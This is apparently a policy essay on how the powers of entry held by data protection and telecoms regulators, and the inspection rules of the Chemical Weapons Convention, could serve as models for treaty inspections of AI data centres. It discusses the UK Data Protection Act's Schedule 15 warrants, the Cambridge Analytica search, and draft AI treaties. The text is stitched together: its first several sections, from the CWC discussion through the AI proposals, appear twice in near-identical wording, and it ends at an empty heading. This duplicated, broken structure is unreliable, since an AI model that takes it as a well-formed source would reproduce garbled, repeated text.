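# Powers of entry held by data protection and telecoms regulators as models for AI inspection

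## What a treaty inspection requires from national law

Data protection regulators enforce rules on how organisations handle personal information. Telecoms regulators license and supervise phone networks, internet providers and users of the radio spectrum. In many countries both hold powers of entry, which are legal rights to enter premises without the occupier's agreement or under threat of a penalty if the occupier refuses. Depending on the statute, their officials may also copy records, remove equipment, question staff or demand to see a computer system running.

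Several researchers have drafted or outlined treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) under which international inspectors would visit data centres and laboratories. Private companies own most of these buildings, so someone would need a legal right to enter them. Regulators who already enter offices and server rooms may have that right, or their powers could at least be a model for legislators.

A treaty will not usually supply the power to enter a private building. It is an agreement between states. A government that ratifies a treaty with inspections consents to foreign officials working on its territory and promises the other parties that those officials will get in, but the company that owns the building has made no such promise. If the company's guard turns the inspectors away, the state has broken its promise to the other states, but national law determines whether the guard or the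 company has broken any law. In the United Kingdom and most Commonwealth countries, a treaty creates no duties for private persons until parliament passes a statute. Some other constitutions turn ratified treaties into domestic law automatically, but even there the treaty text rarely settles practical matters, such as which official may force a lock, what fine follows a refusal, and whether a judge must first issue a warrant (written permission to enter, search or seize).

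Under international law, a state cannot excuse a failed inspection by citing gaps in its own statutes, so it must close those gaps before inspections begin.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention gets inspectors through the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this problem across a whole private industry. It bans chemical weapons, but it cannot simply ban their ingredients, because many of them also go into plastics, dyes and pesticides. It relies on declarations and visits instead.

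Firms tell their government what they make, and the government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention sorts the chemicals into three lists called Schedules. The UK government (2016) explains in its guidance for plant operators that the Schedules roughly follow how much commercial use a chemical has and how relevant it is to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 lists substances with a history as weapons and little other use. Firms must also declare plants that make certain organic chemicals outside the Schedules, because the equipment is versatile enough to make more dangerous chemicals.

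The OPCW's Technical Secretariat is the treaty inspectorate, the international body whose staff check on site that states and firms keep to the agreement. Most of its work is routine inspection of declared sites, which requires no suspicion of a breach. The inspectors compare the plant with its declaration. Under the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, declared sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical are open to routine inspection. The Secretariat chooses among them at random, using software that weights the selection for factors such as geographical spread, and nobody has to explain why a particular plant was chosen.

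Each state must name a national authority as its link with the OPCW, and this domestic body acts as the intermediary between the inspectorate and the plant. According to guidance from India's authority, NACWC, the Secretariat chooses the plant and sends a standard form with the purpose and type of the inspection, the point of entry into the country and the expected time of arrival. Indian enforcement officers then travel with the team as its official escort. Under the procedure in Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*, the Singaporean authority tells the plant the date and the number of visitors, and sends its own staff beforehand to help the operator prepare. An international inspector therefore arrives with a domestic official whose authority the plant manager already has reason to respect.

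The Convention also fixes how much warning a state receives. These limits are in an annex, but the annexes bind states exactly as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The figures below for routine visits come from the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*.

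| Type of visit | Minimum notice | The notice runs until the team reaches | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, first visit | 72 hours | the point of entry into the country | as agreed for the facility |
| Schedule 1, later visits | 24 hours | the point of entry | as agreed for the facility |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
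| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours | the point of entry | 84 hours |

The treaty requires notice "not less than 120 hours" before the inspection team arrives at a Schedule 3 plant, in the wording that Acts Online's *Notification of inspection* reproduces from South Africa's statute book. Five days' notice probably does little harm at a chemical works, where the reactors and pipework will still be standing when the team arrives. It would be a serious weakness at a data centre, because an operator can stop a computation in seconds and erase its traces well within five days.

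The last row of the table covers challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits made because another state alleges a breach. They can reach any facility or location in the accused state, declared or not. Under the Verification Annex, in the copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the OPCW's Director-General sends the accused state the request, including the site's location, at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. That notice period excludes travel to the site and any dispute over its perimeter. Only inspectors specially designated by the Director-General may take part, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The same part of the annex also provides for watching the site's exits and for managed access, the rules that let inspectors check a fact while the host hides unrelated secrets.

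States have been reluctant to use challenge inspections. Governments have accused one another of breaking the Convention without requesting one, and some officials and analysts have worried that a procedure nobody uses will stop deterring violations. Because the procedure goes unused, hardly any state has had to find out, with 12 hours to spare, whether its law gives inspectors access to a factory whose owner has declared nothing and objects to the inspection.

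The domestic statutes vary in how much they set up. Kiribati's implementing Act, which PacLII hosts, defines an "international inspector" as a person whom the OPCW's Secretariat has designated under the treaty procedure, and includes inspection assistants. Without such a definition, the foreign visitor has no legal identity for a national court to recognise. India's Act, on Indian Kanoon, contains a similar definition and also establishes the national authority. Australia's Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation (1994), goes further. It provides for facility permits, compulsory notifications, record-keeping duties and a power for the responsible director to seek information, and it empowers Australia's own national inspectors to carry out compliance inspections. A state with these provisions in place knows what is on its territory before the OPCW asks, and its own inspectors can lawfully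 check.

### What AI proposals ask inspectors to do

No treaty in force sends inspectors into AI facilities. International proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical methods for controlling the computing power behind AI. The survey also found that the domestic rules tried by the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. None of the three had an independent technical means of checking those figures. The United States revoked its version in January 2025.

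Chips can't yet report on their own use well enough to replace physical inspections. Ansari's survey finds that the methods most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are also the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Until then, verification has to rely heavily on physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also supports physical access, noting that inspections could start immediately if states allowed them. Under its proposal, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are.

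Counting chips shows that the hardware is present, but not what it is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, concentrates on the harder task of verifying how the chips are used. It proposes installing sensors that record physical quantities such as power use, and devices that intercept the data passing between chips, then comparing the results with what the operator has declared. It also proposes interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, much of the equipment still needs development or testing. A legal right to enter and look around also does not obviously include a right to attach a measuring device to an operator's machines and leave it there.

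The most detailed treaty text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The draft is useful even to readers who don't share the group's view of the danger, because its articles and deadlines show what inspectors would need from national law.

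Under the draft, anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must keep it in a facility the state has declared. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors may watch chips being moved between sites. Monitoring at the declared sites is continuous and can combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of computations the operator has declared. American and Chinese on-site inspectors must both approve medium-sized training runs (between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) in writing before they start. The inspectors may look at the code and data but may not take any of it away.

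Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but changed the numbers. The host state must give access within 24 hours of the call. Until then, the site may be under watch, and officials from another state may search people and vehicles as they leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first means the United States and China, must agree to the call. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, which weakens the mechanism where the draft's sponsors would most want it to work.

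The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the duty on the state, which "must" grant access, and mostly leaves the rest to national legislators. No article gives an inspector a right of entry against an unwilling data-centre owner, and none deals with judicial warrants. Each state has to create or empower a domestic agency that can impose penalties, but those penalties are for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for binding private industry, and suggest that the US government could use its power of compulsory purchase to gather chips in fewer places. For permanent inspection, they cite the two resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial power plant, and the federal staff who must be present for American slaughterhouses to operate. These are good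 precedents for constant presence, but the inspectors in both cases are domestic officials.

I don't think it is a mistake for a treaty draft to leave the last step to national statutes, since the Chemical Weapons Convention does the same.

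## What a treaty inspection requires from national law

Data protection regulators enforce the rules on how organisations handle personal information. Telecoms regulators license and supervise phone networks, internet providers and users of the radio spectrum. In many countries both hold powers of entry, which are legal rights to enter premises without the occupier's agreement, or under threat of a penalty if the occupier refuses. Depending on the statute, their officials may also copy records, remove equipment, question staff or demand to see a computer system in operation.

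Several researchers have drafted or sketched treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) under which international inspectors would visit data centres and laboratories. Private companies own most of these buildings, so someone needs a legal right to enter them. Data protection and telecoms regulators, who already enter offices and server rooms, may have that right, or their powers may at least give legislators a model to copy.

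A treaty that provides for inspections does not usually give inspectors a legal power to enter private premises. By ratifying it, a government consents to foreign officials working on its territory and promises the other states that those officials will get in. The company that owns the building has made no such promise. If its guard turns the inspectors away, the state has broken its promise, but national law determines whether the guard or the company has broken any law. In the United Kingdom and most Commonwealth countries, a treaty creates no duties for private persons until parliament passes a statute. Some other constitutions make ratified treaties part of domestic law automatically, but even there the treaty text rarely settles practical matters, such as which official may force a lock, what fine follows a refusal, and whether a judge must first issue a warrant (written permission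 to enter, search or seize).

Under international law, a state cannot use gaps in its own statutes to excuse a failed inspection, so it has to close them before inspections begin.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention gets inspectors through the door

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deals with this problem across a whole private industry. It bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into plastics, dyes and pesticides. Banning those ingredients was never practical, so the Convention relies on declarations and visits.

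Firms declare what they make to their government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Convention sorts the chemicals into three lists, called Schedules. According to the UK government's (2016) guidance on inspections, the Schedules roughly follow a chemical's level of commercial use and its relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains substances with a history as weapons and little other use. Firms must also declare plants that make certain organic chemicals outside the Schedules, because the equipment is versatile enough to make more dangerous ones.

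The OPCW's Technical Secretariat is the treaty inspectorate, the international body whose staff check on site that states and firms comply with the treaty. In a routine inspection, they visit a declared site and compare the plant with its declaration, without needing to suspect a breach. Under the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' website, Schedule 3 inspections cover declared sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of a listed chemical. The Secretariat chooses among these sites at random, weighting the draw for factors such as geographical spread, and does not have to explain why a particular plant was selected.

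Each state must name a national authority as its link with the OPCW, and this body acts as the intermediary between inspectors and the plant. According to guidance from India's authority, NACWC, the Secretariat chooses the plant and sends a standard form stating the purpose and type of the inspection, the point of entry into the country and the expected time of arrival. Indian enforcement officers then act as the team's official escort. Under the procedure in Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*, the Singaporean authority tells the plant the date and the number of visitors, and sends its own people beforehand to help the operator prepare. International inspectors therefore come with a domestic official whom the plant manager already has reason to take seriously.

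The Convention also sets how much warning a state receives. These limits are in an annex, but the annexes bind states just as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The figures below for routine visits follow the American rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections*.

| Type of visit | Minimum notice | The notice runs until the team reaches | Longest visit |
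|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, first visit | 72 hours | the point of entry into the country | as agreed for the facility |
| Schedule 1, later visits | 24 hours | the point of entry | as agreed for the facility |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | the plant | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | the plant | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection | 12 hours | the point of entry | 84 hours |

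Acts Online's *Notification of inspection* reproduces, from South African legislation, the treaty's notice period for Schedule 3 plants, which is "not less than 120 hours" before the team arrives. This generous notice probably does little harm at a chemical works, where the reactors and pipework will still be standing five days later. At a data centre it would be a serious weakness, because an operator can stop a computation in seconds and has a good chance of erasing its traces well within five days.

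The last row of the table covers a different kind of visit, the challenge inspection, which is made at short notice because another state alleges a breach. It can reach any facility or location in the accused state, declared or not. Under the Verification Annex (copy hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), the OPCW's Director-General sends the accused state the request, with the location of the site, at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. Travel from there to the site and any dispute over the site's perimeter add to that time. The part of the annex reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows only specially designated inspectors to take part. It also provides for watching the exits, for managed access (rules that let inspectors check a fact while the host hides unrelated secrets) and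 for a state's constitutional limits on searches.

States have been reluctant to request challenge inspections, even when they have accused one another of breaking the Convention. Some officials and analysts have worried that a procedure nobody uses will stop deterring anyone. The lack of requests also means that hardly any state has had to find out, at 12 hours' notice, whether its national law lets inspectors into a factory whose owner has declared nothing and objects to the inspection.

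The domestic statutes vary in how much of an inspection system they set up. Kiribati's implementing Act, on the legal database PacLII, defines an "international inspector" as a person whom the OPCW's Secretariat has designated under the treaty procedure, and includes inspection assistants. A plant manager or a court can use this definition to determine which foreigners the Act covers. India's Act, on Indian Kanoon, contains a similar definition and also sets up the national authority. Australia's Act, in the Federal Register of Legislation (1994), requires facility permits, notifications and record-keeping, allows the responsible director to seek information, and provides for compliance inspections by Australia's own national inspectors. A state with all these provisions in place knows a good deal about what is on its territory before the OPCW asks, and has its own inspectors who can lawfully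 check.

### What AI proposals ask inspectors to do

No treaty in force sends inspectors into AI facilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 technical methods for controlling the computing power behind AI. Ansari writes that international proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Ansari also found that the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. The United States revoked its approach in January 2025.

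Ansari's survey finds that the chip-based reporting methods most useful for a treaty, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips carry them. Until then, much of the verification will require physical access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspections could start immediately if states allowed them. Their inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips are not moved.

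Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, which is harder to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on this harder task. It proposes attaching devices to intercept the data passing between chips, installing sensors to record quantities such as power use, and comparing the results with what the operator has declared. It also proposes staff interviews and whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, much of the equipment still needs development or testing. Installing it also raises a legal problem, because a right to enter and look around does not obviously include a right to wire a measuring device into somebody else's machines and leave it there.

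The fullest of these texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans at every mental task. Readers who don't share the institute's view of the danger can still use the draft's articles and deadlines to work out what its inspectors would need from national law.

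Under the draft, any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must sit in a facility that the state has declared. Each state has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors may watch chips move between sites. Checking at the declared sites is continuous and can combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of computations that the operator has declared. For medium-sized training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing before it starts. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

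Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those for chemical weapons but changed the numbers. The host state must give access within 24 hours of a call for inspection. Meanwhile, other states may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. However, every member of the treaty's executive council must agree to the call, and at first the members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own soil, which is a major weakness in a mechanism meant to reassure each about the other.

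Scher and colleagues make the state responsible for giving inspectors access and mostly leave national legislators to decide how to bind a data-centre owner who refuses. They require each state to create or empower a domestic agency that can impose penalties, but those penalties are for forbidden research. No article of their draft gives an inspector a right of entry against an unwilling owner, and none deals with judicial warrants. As a precedent for binding private industry, they cite the 1998 American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also suggest that the US government could use its power of compulsory purchase to gather chips into fewer places. For permanent inspection, they point to the two resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial power plant, and to the federal staff without whom American slaughterhouses may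 not operate. Those are good precedents for constant presence, but in both cases the inspectors are domestic officials.

That is not a mistake in a treaty draft, since the chemical treaty also depends on national statutes for the last step. But the 24-hour deadline leaves no time to write the statute afterwards.

### Why look to data protection and telecoms regulators

A legislature can adapt an existing power of entry more quickly than it can write a new one, and the powers held by data protection and telecoms regulators are plausible models. Both kinds of regulator deal with firms whose business runs on computers, and both have had to work out what it means to inspect a database or a piece of network equipment.

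These regulators have powers of varying strength. The weakest is the information notice, a binding written demand for documents or answers, with a penalty for failing to reply. An assessment notice or audit notice obliges a firm to let the regulator examine its premises, equipment, records or staff. The strongest power is entry with a warrant. For routine inspections, American law allows a judge to grant an administrative warrant based on a neutral plan for selecting sites, without suspicion of the particular firm. The OPCW's random draw among Schedule 3 plants looks much like such a plan.

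A second reason comes from the European Union's AI Act, which leaves much of its enforcement to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce EU product rules. Each member state chooses its own. For certain high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts, the Act points states towards their data protection regulators or another body that meets the same conditions. The German government's bill for applying the Act proposed the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. In Slovenia, the communications regulator AKOS publishes guidance to firms on the Act, though that alone does not make it the enforcer.

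National regulators are a less close fit for treaty inspection than they first appear. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* how amendments to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, divide supervision. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, also supervises AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, including those used in the administration of justice, criminal investigation and border control, and those of certain financial institutions. A treaty inspectorate would care most about the companies that train the largest models, and those companies answer mainly to the Commission. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so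 national regulators will have little practice in enforcing them before then. The case for studying telecoms and data protection regulators therefore rests on the powers they already use in their older work.

### Four questions for every power

Those powers come from many statutes that use different terms. Asking the same four questions about each power makes them comparable, and the AI proposals suggest which answers would be sufficient.

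Declared data centres are the easiest sites for a power of entry to cover, but treaty inspectors may need to enter other places too. Scher and colleagues would also monitor chip factories and send inspectors to any site with unexplained high electricity use. They mention visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data centre. A power that covers only the premises of licensed network operators, or only places where someone processes personal data, might not extend to a smelter.

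Inspectors also need legal power to examine what is inside. Regulators' statutes often describe this power in terms of documents and information, but a treaty inspector needs to read serial numbers off chips, look at cabling, take power readings, see code and interview engineers. Searching a lorry at the gate requires a separate power, since the lorry may by then be on a public road.

The trigger for a power of entry is the condition that allows officials to use it. Routine inspections need a trigger that does not require suspicion. Challenge inspections start from an allegation by another government, whose evidence may come from its intelligence services. A national judge who has to find reasonable grounds for suspicion may never see that evidence.

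The last question is how soon after the decision to inspect the inspectors must reach the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows between 12 hours and five days, counted from different starting points. Scher and colleagues allow 24 hours for a challenge inspection. On the first day of their treaty, they would have domestic and international staff at the major data centres, with monitoring of every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents as the immediate priority. Timing also includes how long officials may stay. Most of the visits in the Convention's table end within days, whereas the AI proposals assume that inspectors or instruments will remain for years.

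## Entry on suspicion under data protection law

Entry on suspicion is a power of entry that officials may use only when they have grounds to think somebody has broken the law, as with a police search warrant. The United Kingdom's data protection regulator has a similar power under Schedule 15 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which sets out the procedure from the application to a judge to the return of the used warrant.

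That regulator was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) until a new body, the Information Commission, took over its functions and existing powers on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The new body still calls itself the ICO, according to Mondaq's *What The ICO's Transformation Into The Information Commission Means For Your Organisation* (2026).

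### How the regulator gets a warrant

Only the regulator can apply for a Schedule 15 warrant, and it must support the application with sworn evidence. A High Court judge, a circuit judge or a district judge in the magistrates' courts can issue the warrant. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own equivalents.

To grant a warrant on the main ground, the judge must find "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that a firm has failed in certain duties under data protection law, or that someone has committed an offence under the Act. The judge must also find reasonable grounds for suspecting that evidence is on the premises or can be viewed using equipment there. Even then, the judge "may" grant the warrant but does not have to.

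Data protection law places duties on controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and on processors, which handle it for them. These duties include processing data lawfully and securely, respecting people's rights over their data and reporting data breaches. None of them limits how much computing power a company uses or what it trains, so a judge could have overwhelming evidence of a training run that a treaty forbids and still have no ground for a warrant. The text used to train large language models usually includes some personal data, so the regulator might find a data protection violation to investigate. But if it used that violation as a pretext for counting chips, the company would have a good argument that the regulator was misusing its power.

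The second ground applies when a firm has failed to comply with an assessment notice, the regulator's binding demand for an examination. It does not require suspicion of a breach. The judge must be satisfied that the firm disobeyed the notice, and the warrant covers only the premises the notice specified. The warrant's purpose is to let the regulator find out whether the firm is complying with the law.

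The Act gives extra protection to journalism, academic work, art and literature. A judge may not issue a warrant over personal data processed for these purposes until the regulator's formal determination about the processing has taken effect. The ICO's *Data Protection Enforcement Procedural Guidance* (2025), a draft for consultation, explains that a determination takes effect only once the time for an appeal has run out or any appeal has ended. A university AI laboratory might use this rule to hold up a search for months. An AI statute modelled on Schedule 15 would have little reason to keep the rule, at least for laboratories with large clusters.

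### Seven days' notice and its exceptions

On either ground, a judge can normally issue the warrant only if the regulator has met three conditions. It must have given the occupier seven days' written notice demanding access. It must then have asked for access at a reasonable hour and been unreasonably refused, either at the door or, once inside, when its staff tried to search or test equipment. Finally, it must have told the occupier about the application, so that the occupier can argue against the warrant before the judge. An assessment notice does not count as the seven days' notice, even if it demanded entry to the same building.

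The judge can excuse the regulator from these steps if they would defeat the object of the entry or if the regulator needs access urgently. The first reason would often be easy to argue for a data centre, because an operator can delete records quickly. The second could apply even when nobody suspects the operator of planning to destroy anything.

Without an exception, Schedule 15 is too slow for the AI treaty proposals, because the seven days' notice alone is seven times the 24 hours that Scher and colleagues allow for a challenge inspection. If an exception applies, the timing depends on how quickly officials can prepare sworn evidence and find a judge, and the statute sets no deadline for either.

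### What officials may do inside

Every Schedule 15 warrant must allow the regulator's officials to enter and search the premises, and to "inspect, examine, operate and test" equipment used or intended for processing personal data. Officials may seize documents and other material that may be evidence. They may also require anyone on the premises to copy information viewable on the equipment, explain it, and answer other questions reasonably needed to establish whether the firm has complied.

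These powers cover much of what an AI inspector would want to do. An official could have a server switched on, read its logs and ask an engineer what a file is for. The limit to equipment used for personal data is awkward because an inspector may have to examine a rack of chips to find out what it processes. A power to operate and test a machine also does not clearly cover leaving a measuring device attached to it. The warrant lasts only seven days, starting on the day the judge issues it, so it cannot support the continuous monitoring in the AI proposals.

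In the Schedule, "premises" include vehicles and vessels, so a warrant could cover a lorry carrying servers away from a site if the application specified it. The person executing the warrant may use reasonable force, and must act at a reasonable hour unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the search. It is an offence to intentionally obstruct the search, or to fail without reasonable excuse to give the help that officials reasonably require. The warrant authorises only the regulator's own officers and staff, so a foreign inspector would need a separate legal basis.

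Occupiers have some safeguards. If the occupier is present, officials must show them the warrant and give them a copy. Officials must also give a receipt for anything they seize, if asked. Afterwards they must return the warrant to the court with a written statement of the powers they used. Prosecutors can use a person's explanations during the search against that person only in limited cases, such as a prosecution for making false statements.

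The protection for legal advice covers only a client's communications with a lawyer about data protection law and communications made for legal proceedings under that law. A company's legal advice on other subjects is not exempt if it may be evidence. The ICO concedes in its draft guidance that statutes do not commonly override legal privilege like this, but says Parliament wanted the regulator to be able to investigate law firms. If a dispute arises during a search, the official present may ask for the papers to be sealed in an envelope, and the ICO will consider having an independent lawyer review them. Inspectors in an AI laboratory could use the same method for other disputed material, such as unpublished research.

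### The Cambridge Analytica search

The best-documented entry by a data protection regulator was into Cambridge Analytica's London premises in March 2018, under the older Data Protection Act 1998. Cambridge Analytica was the trading name of a group of political consultancies that included SCL Elections Ltd. *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix* (Moulder, 2024) recounts how SCL Elections hired the firm Global Science Research in 2014 to survey about 40,000 Facebook users. Those users also let the firm collect data on their friends, and the firm delivered a personality model covering about 26 million people.

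The ICO suspected that the data had been obtained unlawfully. *The Information Commissioner's Office v SCL Elections Ltd* (Leonard, 2018), the ruling by the judge who granted the warrant, sets out the correspondence from the first demand onwards. The times for the night of the search come from ICLR's *Weekly Notes* (2018), a legal news bulletin, and an ICO statement quoted by The Washington Times (2018).

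| Date in March 2018 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March | The ICO demands access to the premises at midday on 15 March |
| 14 March | SCL Elections asks for more time and says that it holds no data from Global Science Research |
| 15 March | The company promises documents by 29 March |
| 16 March | The ICO rejects that timetable and demands entry on 21 March |
| 19 March | The Information Commissioner says on television that she will apply for a warrant |
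| 20 March | The ICO signs its application; the company promises not to delete anything but does not agree to entry |
| 23 March, about 19:00 | The judge grants the warrant |
| 23 March, 20:00 | ICO staff enter |
| 24 March, about 03:00 | ICO staff leave |

Sixteen days passed between the demand and the entry, and for most of that time only the company's good faith protected the data. Part of the delay was the ICO's choice. Its letter of 7 March also let the company hand over the material voluntarily, and the ICO did not withdraw that option and set a new date for entry until 16 March. The ICO could also have asked to skip the notice procedure under a similar exception for urgent cases in the 1998 Act, but it did not.

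Procedural problems added several more days. The application first went to a High Court judge, but the 1998 Act allowed only circuit judges and district judges to issue these warrants, so it had to go to Leonard, a circuit judge. According to ICLR, the hearing then had to change courtrooms because the recording equipment was not working. BBC's *Cambridge Analytica offices searched over data storage* reported that officials entered less than an hour after the warrant was granted. About 20 of them took part, according to a Reuters report cited by The Washington Times.

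Leonard's reasons show how little a suspicion test can require. SCL Elections argued that the ICO needed stronger grounds for believing that evidence was on the premises than for suspecting a breach, but Leonard held that the same "reasonable grounds" standard applied to both. The company also argued that it might have believed it was entitled to the data, which would be a defence to the suspected offence. Leonard left that question for any eventual trial.

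The main evidence came from Christopher Wylie, a former contractor, who had last seen the data in September 2014. The company produced evidence that it had since erased the data from its servers. Leonard found that traces might remain and that the ICO was entitled to look for them. This finding did not require Leonard to conclude that the company's witness was lying. The same reasoning would help an AI inspector whose target claims to have deleted a model, since logs and fragments may survive.

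The ICO had named two data protection principles in its application, and the judge refused to let it rely on others at the hearing. He also considered whether the search was proportionate. But he did not accept that the company's offer to hand over documents prevented a warrant, because the ICO was entitled to go in and see for itself whether there was anything relevant.

The officials seized several servers, a good deal of evidence and the company's accounting books, according to a 2019 judgment published by The National Archives. The group went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 3 May 2018. Mills & Reeve's *Cambridge Analytica* (2019) records that SCL Elections later pleaded guilty to failing to comply with an ICO enforcement notice. This offence was separate from the suspected unlawful obtaining of data that had justified the search.

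Investors later sued the group's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, partly for being uncooperative with the ICO, and lost. A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica* quotes the court's finding that there "was good reason to resist a wide ranging search with no clear limits". Together with Leonard's ruling, this means that a regulator can be entitled to a warrant while the directors are entitled to insist that it get one. An AI company's lawyers could well advise it to do the same, so a state that has promised access within 24 hours should plan for a refusal.

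### What changed after 2018

Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the ICO* reported that the Commissioner was already asking Parliament for stronger enforcement powers in March 2018. The Data Protection Act 2018 came into force two months after the search. It let High Court judges issue warrants too, which removed the obstacle that had delayed the ICO's application. It also let the ICO serve assessment notices on private companies generally, with very short deadlines in some cases of suspected wrongdoing, and made it an offence to destroy or falsify information the regulator has demanded.

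The regulator gained a general power to compel interviews only with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Schedule 15 had already allowed officials to question people they found on the premises, but they could not have used it to question an engineer who was working from home that day. The regulator can now summon a person to answer questions without first entering a building, and can fine someone who does not comply. It can also require a firm to pay for a technical report. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

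### One European rule and several national procedures

Schedule 15 derives from a European rule that contains very little procedure. Article 58(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives each national regulator the power to access any premises of a controller or processor, including its data processing equipment. The regulator must use this power in accordance with EU or national procedural law. The article does not require suspicion or a warrant. The recitals, which explain the Regulation's purpose, note that national law may impose requirements such as prior approval by a judge.

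France involves a judge mainly when the occupier objects. Under Article 19 of its Data Protection Act, officials of the regulator, the CNIL, may enter business premises between 6 a.m. and 9 p.m. after informing the public prosecutor. They do not have to suspect a breach. They must tell the person in charge of the premises about the right to object, and if that person objects, the visit can go ahead only with a judge's authorisation. Visits to cooperative firms therefore usually take up none of a judge's time. In urgent or serious cases, or where someone might destroy or hide documents, the CNIL can get the authorisation in advance. The occupier then has no right to object and cannot use an objection to delay the visit.

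In Ireland, the regulator appoints authorised officers in writing. Better Regulation's *Regulation 19 Powers of authorised officers* (2011) reproduces their powers under the country's rules on privacy in electronic communications. An officer may enter premises "at any reasonable time" if they reasonably believe a controller or processor occupies them, and may operate and test the data equipment there. The officer must be seeking information that the regulator needs for its work under those rules, but does not need any sign of a breach. Ireland's main Data Protection Act of 2018 also uses authorised officers.

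Australia, which is outside the GDPR, separates the two kinds of entry more clearly than any of the European statutes. Its Regulatory Powers Act of 2014 is a template that other federal statutes can adopt, and Parliament applied it to privacy law in 2024. Officials may enter with the occupier's consent or with a warrant. A magistrate or judge may issue a monitoring warrant if satisfied that access is reasonably necessary to check whether somebody is complying with the law. An investigation warrant requires reasonable grounds to suspect that evidence of a breach is on the premises, or will be within 72 hours. Monitoring under the template can also extend to checking whether information a firm has given the government is correct, much as treaty inspectors compare a site with its declaration.

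### How often regulators go in

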